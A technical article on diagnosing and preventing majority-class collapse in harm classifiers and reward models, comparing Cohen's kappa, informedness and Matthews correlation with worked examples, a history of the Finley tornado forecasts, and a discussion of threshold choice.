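# Training harm classifiers and reward models on kappa or informedness to prevent collapse onto the majority class

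## Why a classifier that never flags anything can score well, and how chance correction changes the score

A harm classifier is a model that estimates the probability that a piece of text, such as a message to a chatbot, is harmful. The operator of the service decides what counts as harmful, which might include threats or instructions for making a weapon. The operator also picks a cut-off and blocks the messages that score above it, or sends them to a human reviewer. Developers usually build a classifier by collecting messages that people have labelled and adjusting a neural network until its estimates fit the labels.

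A reward model scores the output of another model. Developers use the scores to train the other model or to choose the best of several answers it has produced. Many reward models learn from pairs of answers that people have compared, and they return a number on no fixed scale. A verifier is a reward model that returns a verdict such as "correct" or "incorrect", often after writing out some reasoning, so it is also a classifier.

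Harm classifiers and reward models often have to detect something rare, since most messages are harmless and a capable model gets most easy problems right. If 1% of messages are harmful, a program that answers "harmless" every time is right 99% of the time but catches no harmful messages. Neural networks can end up doing nearly the same thing during training, giving almost every input the more common label regardless of its content. This is called majority-class collapse. To prevent it, some researchers train on statistics, chiefly Cohen's kappa and informedness, that subtract whatever a classifier would get right by chance, so a program that never flags anything scores zero.

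### Counting right and wrong answers

Flagging a message means labeling it harmful. Accuracy, kappa and informedness are all calculated from the four counts that make up the confusion matrix. True positives are harmful messages that the classifier flags, and false negatives are harmful messages that it misses. False positives are harmless messages that it flags, and true negatives are harmless messages that it doesn't flag.

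Prevalence, π, is the share of all messages that are harmful. The flag rate, q, is the share that the classifier flags. *Evaluation* (Powers, 2020), a revision of a 2011 article, treats prevalence as a fact about the population and the flag rate, which it calls "bias", as something the designer controls, for instance by moving a threshold. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful.

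Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is a weighted average of the performance on the two classes:

accuracy = π × recall + (1 − π) × (1 − false positive rate)

When π is 0.01, harmful messages determine only 1% of the accuracy score. Catching all of them instead of none adds one percentage point of accuracy, and a false positive rate of just over 1% cancels that gain. For this reason, *The Challenge of Machine Learning in Space Weather Nowcasting and Forecasting* (Camporeale, 2019), a review of a field where the events of interest are also rare, marks accuracy as unsuitable for large datasets with far more negatives than positives.

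People can exploit the same weakness on purpose. *A computationally and cognitively plausible model of supervised and unsupervised learning* (Powers, 2020) gives the example of the word "water", which is a noun perhaps 90% of the time, so a program that always answers "noun" beats a part-of-speech tagger that is right 75% of the time. *Evaluation Evaluation* (Powers, 2015) uses the same example to illustrate how language researchers raised their tagging and parsing scores by defaulting to the most common label and giving up on finding the correct one.

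### Subtracting chance

Informedness, written J, is recall minus the false positive rate. A classifier that flags 95% of harmful messages and 5% of harmless ones has a J of 0.90. Balanced accuracy, a more familiar measure, is J rescaled to (J + 1)/2.

Cohen's kappa, written κ, starts from accuracy. Imagine a program with the same flag rate q that scatters its flags over the messages at random. It would agree with the truth on a share πq + (1 − π)(1 − q) of them, and this is the expected accuracy. Kappa is the classifier's accuracy minus the expected accuracy, divided by the most that the difference could be:

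κ = (accuracy − expected accuracy) / (1 − expected accuracy)

The Matthews correlation, MCC, is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the true labels and the classifier's labels, both coded as 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. J, κ and MCC are all 1 for a perfect classifier, 0 for one that performs at chance, and negative for one that does worse than chance.

The three definitions look unrelated, but a little algebra brings them to a common form. Let T be the share of all messages that are true positives. Recall is then T/π. The flags that miss the harmful messages must land on harmless ones, so the false positive rate is (q − T)/(1 − π). Subtracting one from the other gives

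J = (T − πq) / (π(1 − π))

For κ, the share of true negatives is 1 − π − q + T, which makes accuracy equal to 1 − π − q + 2T. Expected accuracy is the same expression with πq in place of T. The difference between the two is 2(T − πq), the room left above expected accuracy is π + q − 2πq, and so

κ = 2(T − πq) / (π + q − 2πq)

The correlation coefficient divides a covariance by two standard deviations, which gives

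MCC = (T − πq) / √(π(1 − π)q(1 − q))

The shared numerator, T − πq, is that covariance. Let Y be 1 for a harmful message and 0 otherwise, and let F be 1 for a flagged message and 0 otherwise. The covariance of Y and F is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. YF is 1 only for a true positive, so its average is T. The averages of Y and F are π and q.

A classifier that always gives the same answer has zero covariance with the truth, so the numerator is zero. If it never flags, T and q are both 0, and if it always flags, T equals π and q equals 1. The numerator is zero for every value of π, whereas the accuracy of a constant classifier depends on π. Flags assigned at random also have zero covariance with the truth on average, though in any finite sample the covariance will be slightly above or below zero. The MCC of a constant classifier needs a convention because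 its denominator is also zero; Powers takes it to be zero as a limit.

The three statistics have different denominators. The denominator of J depends only on the messages, so on a fixed dataset J is the covariance multiplied by a constant. The denominators of κ and MCC also depend on how often the classifier flags. When the flag rate equals the prevalence, all three denominators are the same (after cancelling the 2 in κ), so the three statistics are equal.

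### Three classifiers on one stream

Suppose three classifiers screen the same 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. The first never flags anything. Classifier A flags 95% of the harmful messages and 5% of the harmless ones. Classifier B flags 60% of the harmful messages and 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Never flag | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages flagged, of 1,000 | 0 | 950 | 600 |
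| Harmless messages flagged, of 99,000 | 0 | 4,950 | 99 |
| Accuracy | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| Precision | undefined | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| J | 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| κ | 0 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| MCC | 0 (by convention) | 0.38 | 0.72 |

A has the lowest accuracy of the three, four points below the classifier that never flags anything. J, κ and MCC all rank that classifier last.

J and κ rank the working classifiers differently. A scores higher on J (0.90 against 0.60), while B scores higher on κ (0.70 against 0.26) and also on MCC. A flags 5.9% of the stream. Flagging at random at that rate would give an accuracy of 0.932, which leaves 0.068 to gain. A gains 0.018 of that, or about 26%, which is its κ.

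Powers gives another formula for κ that shows why it disagrees with J. Kappa equals the covariance divided by the sum of the covariance and the average of the false-positive and false-negative shares. Counted in messages, A has a covariance of 891 and an average error count of 2,500, so its κ is 891/3,391, or 0.26. B has a covariance of 593 and an average error count of about 250, which gives 0.70. Almost all of A's errors are its 4,950 false alarms. Kappa weighs their number directly against the covariance, whereas J divides them by the 99,000 harmless messages, and the resulting 5% rate lowers A's score by only 0.05. An operator who cares most about missed harm will find J's ranking natural, while one whose reviewers have to read every flagged message may well prefer κ's.

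*ADABOOK & MULTIBOOK* (2020), also by Powers, notes that κ can rise while J falls when the flag rate departs from the prevalence. A flags nearly six times as many messages as are harmful, and B flags about 0.7 times as many. The conflict in Powers's own example is much milder. Between two tables of 100 cases, κ rises from 0.186 to 0.213 while J falls from 0.200 to 0.199, and the prevalence also changes, from 60% to 68%. The choice of statistic seldom matters much at 50% or 60% prevalence, but it can reverse a ranking at 1%.

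### Where the statistics come from

Weather forecasters met this problem in the spring of 1884, when Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began issuing forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" for eighteen districts of the central and eastern United States. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools the results into one table of 2,803 forecasts. Tornadoes occurred on 51 of those occasions, a prevalence of 1.8%. Finley forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times. His "no tornado" forecasts were right 2,680 times, so his overall accuracy was 96.6%. G. K. Gilbert soon replied that a forecaster who said "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%.

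Finley's forecasts did contain information, with a J of 0.52 and a κ of 0.36. Gilbert's forecaster, who never predicts a tornado, scores zero on both. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, describes Finley's forecasts as 52% able to separate the tornado cases from the others and as a 36% improvement in accuracy over random chance. Chance alone would have given Finley only about two correct tornado forecasts.

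Both statistics date from that controversy. The philosopher C. S. Peirce published J in November 1884. He derived it by imagining a forecaster who is infallible on some share of occasions and guesses at random on the rest; J is the infallible share. Classifier A has a J of 0.90, so it performs exactly like a program that always labels 90% of messages correctly and tosses a fair coin for the other 10%.

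The mathematician M. H. Doolittle derived the square of the MCC in work published in 1885. In 1888, Doolittle derived κ by removing chance hits from Finley's accuracy, but had little faith in it, writing that "it is not maintained that it has any scientific value". The objection was that success at forecasting tornadoes differs from success at forecasting their absence, and that averaging the two is not useful, with or without chance correction. The same objection applies to reporting a single κ for a harm classifier. Reporting recall and the false positive rate alongside κ is an easy remedy.

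Later authors rediscovered the formulas and gave them their current names. Meteorologists call κ the Heidke skill score, after a 1926 paper. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced it in 1960 to measure agreement between two judges who sort the same cases into categories, when neither judge's answers count as the truth. The statistician W. J. Youden proposed J in 1950 for rating medical tests, and weather forecasters have called it the true skill statistic since 1987, as Murphy recounts. The MCC is named after Brian Matthews, who used it in 1975 to evaluate predictions of protein structure.

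Camporeale lists two formulas under the name "Heidke skill score". The first compares a classifier with random forecasts and is the same as κ. The second compares it with always answering "no", and equals true positives minus false positives, divided by the number of real positives. On the running example, the second formula gives B a score of 0.50 and A a score of −4. It is a linear rescaling of accuracy, so it ranks classifiers exactly as accuracy does.

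Powers derived J from gambling and named it informedness. At fair odds, guessing earns nothing on average, and informedness measures how much a bettor gains by knowing something. In the running example, each flag is a bet that a message is harmful. At fair odds for a 1% event, a correct flag wins 100 units and a wrong one loses about 1.01. Classifier A wins 95,000 units on its 950 correct flags and loses 5,000 on its false alarms. Its profit of 90,000 units over 100,000 messages averages 0.90 per message, which is its J. A program that never flags places no bets, and one that flags everything wins 100,000 units and loses 100,000, so both have a J of 0.

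If a statistic is the right way to judge a classifier, it makes sense to train on it too. Powers calls learning algorithms that optimise a chance-corrected measure the major area for future work, and had already tried the idea in boosting, which combines many weak classifiers. Powers also claims that optimising informedness will also optimise plain accuracy. That cannot hold in general when positives are rare, because classifier A has the highest J of the three in the table and the lowest accuracy.

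### Log loss and the cut at 0.5

Developers rarely train a neural network on accuracy itself, because accuracy changes only when an answer flips between right and wrong, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't use it. They usually train on log loss, also called cross-entropy, which fails in a different way.

A network outputs a raw score called the logit, which can be any number. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts a logit z into a probability between 0 and 1. The logit is the log-odds of that probability, so a logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and a logit of −4.6 to about 0.01. The system flags a message when its probability exceeds a threshold, which most software sets to 0.5 by default.

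Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label, averaged over the examples. It grows without limit as the model approaches certainty in the wrong answer, as Camporeale notes, so a network that gave every message a zero probability of harm would have infinite loss if any message were harmful. A model minimizes log loss by giving the true probability. If a share p of the messages that look alike to the model are harmful, and the model gives each of them a probability s of harm, its average loss on them is −p log s − (1 − p) log(1 − s). The derivative with respect to s is (s − p)/(s(1 − s)), which is zero only at s = p, where the loss is lowest. A model that gives the true probability everywhere is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 30% of the messages it rates at 0.3 are harmful. Real models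 often need an extra correction after training to be calibrated.

So log loss does not favor a model that ignores its input, as accuracy can. But a model trained on log loss may still flag nothing when the system flags only messages with a probability of at least 0.5. Suppose a network has learned to pick out 2,000 suspicious messages from the 100,000, and that 600 of these are harmful, as are 400 of the other 98,000. The probabilities that minimize log loss are then 0.30 for the suspicious group and about 0.004 for the rest. A suspicious message is more than seventy times as likely to be harmful, but no message reaches 0.5, so the network flags nothing. Its accuracy is 0.99, and its J and κ are zero.

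A second network has learned only the base rate and outputs 0.01 for every message. Its log loss, in natural logarithms, is 0.056, compared with 0.038 for the network that found the suspicious group. At a threshold of 0.5, neither network flags anything. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 makes the better network flag its 2,000 suspicious messages. Its J then rises from 0 to 0.59 and its κ from 0 to 0.39, although its accuracy drops from 0.99 to 0.982. The second network's J stays at 0 at any threshold, because it flags either all of the messages or none of them.

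## Testing whether a classifier has collapsed, and for what reason

Both networks just described flag nothing at a threshold of 0.5, but lowering the threshold fixes only the one that identified the suspicious group. It is therefore worth finding out why a classifier has stopped flagging messages before changing its loss. Five tests on messages held out of training can usually show the reason.

### Five tests

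The easiest test is to compare the flag rate with the prevalence, π. A classifier that flags few or no messages has probably collapsed. Measuring the flag rate requires no labels, so an operator can also monitor it on live traffic. But a flag rate close to π is little evidence that the classifier works, because if 1% of messages are harmful, a program that flags 1% of messages at random also has a flag rate close to π.

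Developers should next compute recall on each class, and on each kind of harm if their labels distinguish several, because overall figures can hide a total failure on some of them. In *Beyond Small-Loss*, Li and Wang (2026) trained small classifiers to sort images of skin lesions into eight diagnoses, after replacing 40% of the training labels with incorrect, similar-looking diagnoses. The Co-Teaching training method reached 68% accuracy but recognised no images from three of the rare diagnoses, and its average recall across all eight was 35%. An ordinary classifier with class weights, trained on the same faulty labels, found between 50% and 72% of the images in those three classes.

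Flag rate and recall depend on the chosen threshold, whereas the precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. If the scores are unrelated to the labels, about 1% of the messages above any threshold are harmful, so the curve is roughly flat at π and the area under it is about 0.01. The network that found the suspicious group has a precision of 0.30 at a recall of 0.60, and a precision of 0.01 when it flags every message. The area under its curve, computed by the usual stepwise method, is about 0.18, eighteen times the chance level, even though the network flags nothing at a threshold of 0.5.

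Many developers instead report the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate. Its chance level is 0.5 at any prevalence, and the same network scores 0.79. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn that ROC plots can mislead people about unbalanced data because a low false positive rate looks better than it is. Classifier A has a false positive rate of 5%, but only 16% of its flags are right. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the common claim that the precision-recall area is generally better for comparing models on unbalanced data. They show that it can unduly favour improvements in subgroups where positives are more frequent. That objection matters when choosing between working models, but either area will reveal a collapse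 if the developer compares it with the right chance level.

The fourth test is to plot the scores of harmful and harmless messages as two histograms, each scaled to the same area so that the harmful messages remain visible beside the 99,000 harmless ones. Logits work better than probabilities here because the probabilities bunch up near zero. A network that has learned only the base rate puts both classes in one narrow spike at −4.6, the logit of 1%. The network with the suspicious group has two spikes, at −0.85 and −5.5, both below the threshold of 0, and 60% of the harmful messages are in the spike at −0.85.

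The last test compares the log loss with that of a constant answer equal to the base rate, which is

−π log π − (1 − π) log(1 − π)

Predicting the base rate for every message gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.693 when half the messages are harmful and 0.056 when 1% are. Someone used to balanced data could easily mistake 0.056 for an excellent result when the network has learned nothing about individual messages. Dividing the network's loss by the loss of this constant prediction gives a figure that is easier to interpret. The network with the suspicious group has a loss of 0.038, about a third lower than the constant prediction's. When 1% of messages are harmful, a held-out loss above 0.056 means the model's probabilities are worse than the constant prediction, usually because the model is overconfident.

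### Four conditions behind the same symptom

The tests, along with two follow-up checks, separate four conditions that call for different remedies.

| | Scores too low | Classes merged | Early collapse | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out precision-recall area | Well above 0.01 | About 0.01 | About 0.01, rising later | About 0.01 |
| Histogram of logits | Harmful messages higher, nearly all below 0 | One spike near −4.6 | One spike near −4.6 that later splits | The two classes overlap |
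| Held-out log loss | Below 0.056 | About 0.056 | About 0.056, falling later | 0.056 or more |
| Rare-class recall in training | Low at 0.5 | Stays near 0 | Recovers | Near 0, or high through memorising |
| Trial run on balanced data | Ranks well | Ranks well | Ranks well | Stays at chance |

Scores that rank examples well but lie below 0.5 are the mildest case, because lowering the threshold fixes the problem. The other three conditions can look identical on a single day of training, so the table includes the last two rows to help distinguish them.

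One follow-up check is to keep training and plot the recall of the rare class on the training data. The other is to train the same network from scratch on a small balanced sample, perhaps 1,000 harmful messages and 1,000 harmless ones, and test how well it ranks held-out messages. If it ranks them well, the data contain a usable signal and the imbalance was probably preventing the network from using it. If the balanced run also stays at chance, the problem is more likely in the data or the architecture, and a chance-corrected loss is unlikely to help.

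### When the representation merges the rare classes

The last layer of a network computes its logits from features, the numbers that the earlier layers extract from the input. If harmful and harmless messages have the same features, no threshold can separate them. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) introduced the term "minority collapse" for a related failure, in which a network stops distinguishing several rare classes from one another. A simplified model predicted this failure, and experiments then confirmed it. The model omits the earlier layers and lets the optimiser choose each training example's features freely, on the grounds that a large enough network could produce almost any features.

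Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, found the exact point at which the rare classes merge in a model of this kind. Their objective is the average log loss plus penalties on the size of the last layer's weights and of the features, with strengths λ_W and λ_H. The two strengths combine into λ = √(λ_W λ_H). Let there be N training examples, with n_B of them in each rare class, and start from a solution that gives two rare classes identical predictions. Measure any separation between them in units that each add λ to the penalty. Separating the classes then lowers the log loss by at most √n_B / N per unit, so they stay merged when

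λ > √n_B / N

The condition is easier to meet when the rare classes are small or the dataset is large. With the penalties and n_B fixed, merging starts once the common classes are larger than the rare ones by a factor of

(1/k_A) × (1/(λ√n_B) − k_B)

where k_A and k_B are the numbers of common and rare classes.

Hong and Ling tested this with ResNet18, a standard image network, on the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 photo collection. With five classes of 500 images and five of 100, the formula gives a merging point of λ = 10/3,000, or 0.0033, and the rare classes did merge there. With three common and seven rare classes, the predicted value of 0.0045 also matched. The researchers then held λ at 0.005 and enlarged the five common classes. As predicted, the rare classes merged when the common ones reached about 300 images each, an imbalance of only 3 to 1.

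The theory was less accurate about complete collapse, in which all the classes merge and the features no longer affect the answer. Hong and Ling predicted it at √n_A / N, where n_A is the size of a common class. This formula gives 0.0075 for the five-and-five experiment and 0.0102 for the three-and-seven one. The real networks had collapsed by 0.0069 in the first experiment and collapsed between 0.0086 and 0.0094 in the second.

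*Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model* (Dang, Tran and colleagues, 2024) derives nearly the same threshold for features that can't be negative, such as those produced by the common ReLU activation. A class collapses if it has no more than N² λ_W λ_H K/(K − 1) examples, where K is the number of classes. For ten classes, this is 11% higher than the class size in Hong and Ling's condition. The paper's main experiments confirmed the predicted arrangement of the features but did not look for the threshold.

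Classes can also merge before anyone trains the classifier. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues, 2026) proves that sufficiently rare classes merge under contrastive learning, which trains a representation by pulling similar examples together and pushing others apart. A harm classifier built on frozen features from such a model could be unable to tell those classes apart.

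These results don't transfer directly to a classifier with only two labels. Hong and Ling's theorem assumes at least two rare classes, and they merge with each other, while the common classes remain distinct. A classifier with separate labels for threats, weapons and self-harm might confuse the three and still tell all of them from harmless messages. For a plain harmful-or-harmless classifier the relevant failure is complete collapse. Applying Hong and Ling's optimality condition to two classes, with an unpenalised constant term in the logits, puts it at

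λ ≥ √(2π(1 − π)/N)

For 100,000 messages, the threshold for λ is 0.0022 if half are harmful and 0.00044 if 1% are, so a penalty about five times weaker can cause collapse in the imbalanced case. The penalties in Hong and Ling's ordinary training runs correspond to a λ of about 0.00003, which is fourteen times too weak even when only 1% of messages are harmful. The balanced trial run with 2,000 messages has a threshold of 0.016, so merging is unlikely to persist in that run.

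The exact figures are only a guide, because Hong and Ling penalised the features explicitly, whereas ordinary weight decay shrinks only the network's weights at every step. They still suggest an easy experiment. If the spike at −4.6 persists late in training and the balanced run works, one can reduce the regularisation and see whether the spike splits.

### When the collapse is only a phase

A spike at the base rate is normal early in training. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* that deep linear networks with bias terms (learned constants added to a layer's output) first learn to give the best constant answer, whatever the input. They saw the same early phase in convolutional networks trained on images. For log loss, the best constant answer is the base rate, so a loss of 0.056 early in training doesn't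 necessarily mean the network has collapsed.

Imbalance makes the phase longer. Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, trained a network on two classes in a ratio of 60 to 1. Recall on the rare class dropped to zero within the first epoch, or pass through the training data, and the network had still not begun to learn that class after about 200 epochs. Let C be the length of the common class's gradient divided by the length of the rare class's, and let α be the angle between the two gradients. A small training step lowers the loss on the rare class only if

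1 + C cos α > 0

Early in training, C is roughly proportional to the imbalance ratio. At 1% prevalence the ratio is 99, and if C is also 99, an angle of just 90.6 degrees means each step makes performance on the rare class worse. Performance can recover once the common class's gradient has shrunk. Francazi and colleagues point out that short tuning runs are therefore less reliable, because they may compare settings before any of the networks has started to learn the rare class.

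*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) derives the delay in a simplified model, where learning to distinguish rare classes from each other takes about √R times as long as learning to distinguish common ones, and R is the imbalance ratio. The paper also reports an experiment with a small network trained on two common and two rare handwritten digits, with R equal to 10. The network distinguished the common digits from each other by step 40, common from rare by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other only at step 183.

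Collapse seems to depend on the number of rare examples as well as the ratio of common to rare ones. *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports training networks on 30 unbalanced two-class datasets. On most of them, recall on the rare class in training fell to 0% before it recovered. This happened on a dataset with a ratio of 36 to 1 and only seven rare examples, but not on one with a ratio of 111 to 1 and more than 1,290 rare examples, although the network learned the rare class more slowly there. The network had no trouble with a dataset that had a ratio of 110 to 1 but well-separated classes. These results are fairly encouraging for someone with 1,000 harmful messages. However, even after reaching 100% recall on rare examples in training, the networks generally had lower recall on those in the test set, so recovery on the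 training data is not enough.

Temporary collapse can last much longer when a model learns from rewards. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, analysed a policy, meaning a model that chooses actions, in about the simplest setting possible. In each round the policy receives one of two contexts and picks one of two actions. The right action for the context earns 0.6 and the wrong one earns 0.4. If the more common context appears with probability ρ, the expected reward is

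0.4 + 0.2 × [ρ p₁ + (1 − ρ) p₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of choosing correctly in the common and the rare context. The part in square brackets is accuracy, with probabilities in place of definite answers.

The policy has weights, whose effect depends on the context, and biases, which favour one action in every context. When the contexts are equally common, the biases stay at zero and the policy learns to choose correctly in both. Otherwise, the biases begin to drift toward the action that suits the more common context, at a rate proportional to 2ρ − 1. With ρ at 0.8, the simulated policy still favoured that action in both contexts after 800,000 updates.

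Chen and colleagues proved that this state is temporary if nothing limits the weights, which eventually grow large enough to override the biases. The collapse ends slowly because the gradient from the rare context contains the factor p₂(1 − p₂), which is close to zero when the policy is confidently wrong. Weight decay can make the collapse permanent. In their calculations with a small amount of weight decay, policies trained with ρ at 0.7 or above ended up strongly favouring one action in both contexts, while the policy trained at 0.6 was close to the balanced one.

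Log loss doesn't have that vanishing factor, so an ordinary classifier should recover sooner than this policy. The analysis applies more directly to verifiers trained with reinforcement learning.

### When the data carry no signal

Sometimes the network can't find a pattern because the inputs don't contain one. For instance, a message may be harmful only in light of earlier messages that the classifier never receives. Wrong labels have a similar effect, and at low prevalence a few are enough. If annotators wrongly mark 1% of the 99,000 harmless messages as harmful, they add 990 false examples to the 1,000 real ones, so about half of the messages labeled harmful are harmless. Before blaming the loss, it helps to check for both problems by having people relabel a couple of hundred of the supposedly harmful messages, using only the text that the classifier receives.

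Methods for handling mislabelled data can cause a collapse. Co-Teaching trains two networks, each of which picks examples with small losses for the other to train on. It assumes that mislabelled examples have large losses. Examples from rare classes often have large losses too, so the method may be discarding them. Li and Wang saw no such collapse on a more balanced set of blood-cell images, which supports this explanation.

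### How far to trust the final test

Once a classifier works, small test sets can't show whether a different loss would give better results. Suppose the test set has 25,000 messages, of which 250 are harmful, and the classifier catches 220 of them. Its recall is 0.88, with a standard error of √(0.88 × 0.12/250), or about 0.02. The false positive rate is estimated from the 24,750 harmless messages, so at a rate of 5% its standard error is only 0.0014. Nearly all of the uncertainty in J therefore comes from the 250 harmful messages, and a 95% interval for J extends about 0.04 on each side of the estimate.

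If two classifiers had separate test sets of this size, their J values would have to differ by nearly 0.06 to be distinguishable from chance. Testing both on the same messages helps, because only the messages they disagree on affect the comparison. If one catches 13 harmful messages that the other misses, and misses 7 that the other catches, its recall is 0.024 higher, but the standard error of that difference is 0.018, so the result could easily be luck. Reducing the standard error of one classifier's recall to 0.005 would take about 4,200 harmful messages, or 420,000 messages in total at 1% prevalence.

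These figures don't account for random variation between training runs. In Li and Wang's experiments, the ordinary classifier's average recall had a standard deviation of 0.8 to 2.8 percentage points across five runs with the same settings. A fair comparison of two losses therefore needs several runs of each.

The test set should also have the prevalence that the classifier will meet in use. Precision and κ depend on the mix of classes, while recall, the false positive rate and J don't, as long as the messages within each class are representative. Classifier A has a precision of 0.16 and a κ of 0.26 on the real stream, but would have 0.95 and 0.90 on a test set that is half harmful. The chance level of the precision-recall area and the constant answer's log loss also change with the mix. A small balanced test set also has too few harmless messages to measure a low false positive rate. On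 250 of them, classifier B, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, would most likely raise no false alarms. If labelling is expensive, it is reasonable to label one harmless message in ten and count each ten times, though this makes the measured false positive rate noisier.

All five tests need repeating after any remedy, because fixing one fault can introduce another. When Mustapha and colleagues duplicated rare examples to balance their training data, recall on the rare class generally improved, but mostly with worse results on the common class. In a harm classifier, the same effect could raise the flag rate from zero to several times the prevalence of harmful messages. It is best to repeat the tests on a validation set and save the final test set for the end, since picking the best of ten remedies on the same 250 harmful messages will favour whichever one scored well by chance.

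## Choosing between kappa, informedness and Matthews correlation

A developer who has found a usable signal in the data and thinks the loss is suppressing it still has to choose a statistic to train on. J, κ and MCC all give a constant classifier a score of zero. However, the number of messages a classifier should flag to maximize its score depends on the statistic, and at 1% prevalence the differences are large.

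### Where each statistic puts the cut

Assume for now that the model outputs the true probability of harm for every message. Suppose a classifier flags a share q of the stream, then flags an additional small share ε, where each added message is harmful with probability s. The flag rate rises by ε, and the share of true positives, T, rises by sε. The best threshold for a statistic is the value of s at which these extra flags leave the statistic unchanged.

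Accuracy is 1 − π − q + 2T, so it changes by (2s − 1)ε and improves when s is above 0.5. J is T − πq divided by a constant. Its numerator changes by (s − π)ε, so J improves when s is above π.

The denominator of κ moves too. The extra flags add 2(s − π)ε to the numerator, 2(T − πq), and (1 − 2π)ε to the denominator, π + q − 2πq. A ratio rises when the ratio of the additions is higher than the ratio so far, just as a student's average rises after an above-average mark. So κ improves when 2(s − π)/(1 − 2π) is greater than κ. At the best cut, κ has reached its highest attainable value, κ*, and solving for s gives the threshold

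(1 − κ*)π + κ*/2

With π at 0.01 and κ* at 0.7, the thresholds are 0.5 for accuracy, 0.01 for J and 0.353 for κ.

In *Consistent Binary Classification with Generalized Performance Metrics* (2014), Koyejo, Natarajan and colleagues proved a general version of this result for any statistic that is a ratio of two weighted sums of the four confusion-matrix counts. They checked it on simulated problems with ten possible inputs by trying all 1,024 classifiers. The theorem also covers F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The best threshold for F1 is half the highest attainable F1, which for rare harms is almost the same as κ's threshold.

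MCC is outside that family because it contains a square root. Narasimhan, Vaish and Agarwal (2014) proved in *On the Statistical Consistency of Plug-in Classifiers for Non-decomposable Performance Measures* that a threshold is still optimal for any continuous measure that increases with recall and with the true negative rate, if the probabilities are spread continuously. When many inputs share the probability at the threshold, a threshold alone can be suboptimal, and simulations in *Online Classification with Complex Metrics* (2016) suggest that the best classifier then flags some inputs at random.

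To find MCC's threshold, one can use a formula from Yan, Koyejo and colleagues (2018), in *Binary Classification with Karmic, Threshold-Quasi-Concave Metrics*. Let a be the amount that the statistic gains when one missed message becomes a caught one, and b the amount it gains when one false alarm becomes a true negative. The threshold is b/(a + b). For MCC this works out to

π + (precision − π) × (1 − 2q)/(2(1 − q))

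with precision and q taken at the best cut. When flags are rare, the last fraction is close to one half, so the threshold lies about midway between the prevalence and the precision. A weak classifier therefore gets a low threshold. *Using Big Data to Enhance the Bosch Production Line Performance* (2017), which predicts faulty products, found its best MCC, 0.227, at a threshold of 0.11.

To illustrate the thresholds, suppose the stream of 100,000 messages contains 600 with a 0.90 probability of harm, 500 at 0.40, 800 at 0.15 and 3,500 at 0.03. The other 94,600 are at about 0.0004. Each row of the table shows the results of flagging every message at or above the stated probability.

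| Lowest probability flagged | Messages flagged | Harmful messages caught | Accuracy | J | κ | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 600 | 540 | 0.995 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 0.40 | 1,100 | 740 | 0.994 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.15 | 1,900 | 860 | 0.988 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 0.03 | 5,400 | 965 | 0.955 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

Accuracy is highest in the top row, κ and MCC in the second, and J in the last. The last row flags nearly five times as many messages as the second. All four rows rank the messages in the same order, so for a model that knows the true probabilities, the choice of statistic only determines how far down the list to flag.

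A model with limited capacity may not be able to rank every part of the list well, so the choice of statistic can affect what it learns as well as where to set the threshold. *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) gives a two-dimensional example with straight-line classifiers. The best line for an F-measure has a markedly different slope from the line that a standard margin-maximising method finds, and moving the threshold can't change a line's slope. I wouldn't expect the same effect in a large network that can fit the whole list, where the threshold probably matters more.

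### What each cut implies about costs

A threshold also implies how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If missing a harmful message is as bad as m false alarms, flagging is worthwhile when s × m is greater than 1 − s. The threshold is therefore 1/(1 + m), and a threshold of t implies that m = (1 − t)/t. Accuracy weights a miss and a false alarm equally. At a threshold of 0.353, κ weights a miss 1.8 times as heavily as a false alarm. The factor is 2.0 for MCC, whose threshold in the table is 0.338, and 99 for J.

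J allows up to 99 false alarms for each additional harmful message caught, a ratio a designer might not choose. If a reviewer needs one minute per flagged message, that is up to 99 minutes of wasted reading, which seems reasonable for a credible threat of violence but far too much for a mild insult. The ratio is harder to defend if the system blocks messages automatically, since up to 99 people would then lose a harmless message for each additional harmful one stopped.

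The factor of 99 depends only on the prevalence π. It equals (1 − π)/π, so it would rise to 999 if harmful messages became ten times rarer, even though each would do as much damage as before. Weighting a miss 99 times as heavily as a false alarm gives never flagging and flagging everything the same total penalty, because the first produces 1,000 misses on the stream and the second produces 99,000 false alarms. At any other ratio, one of these constant answers has a lower penalty, and a model that has learned nothing can reduce its penalty by drifting toward it.

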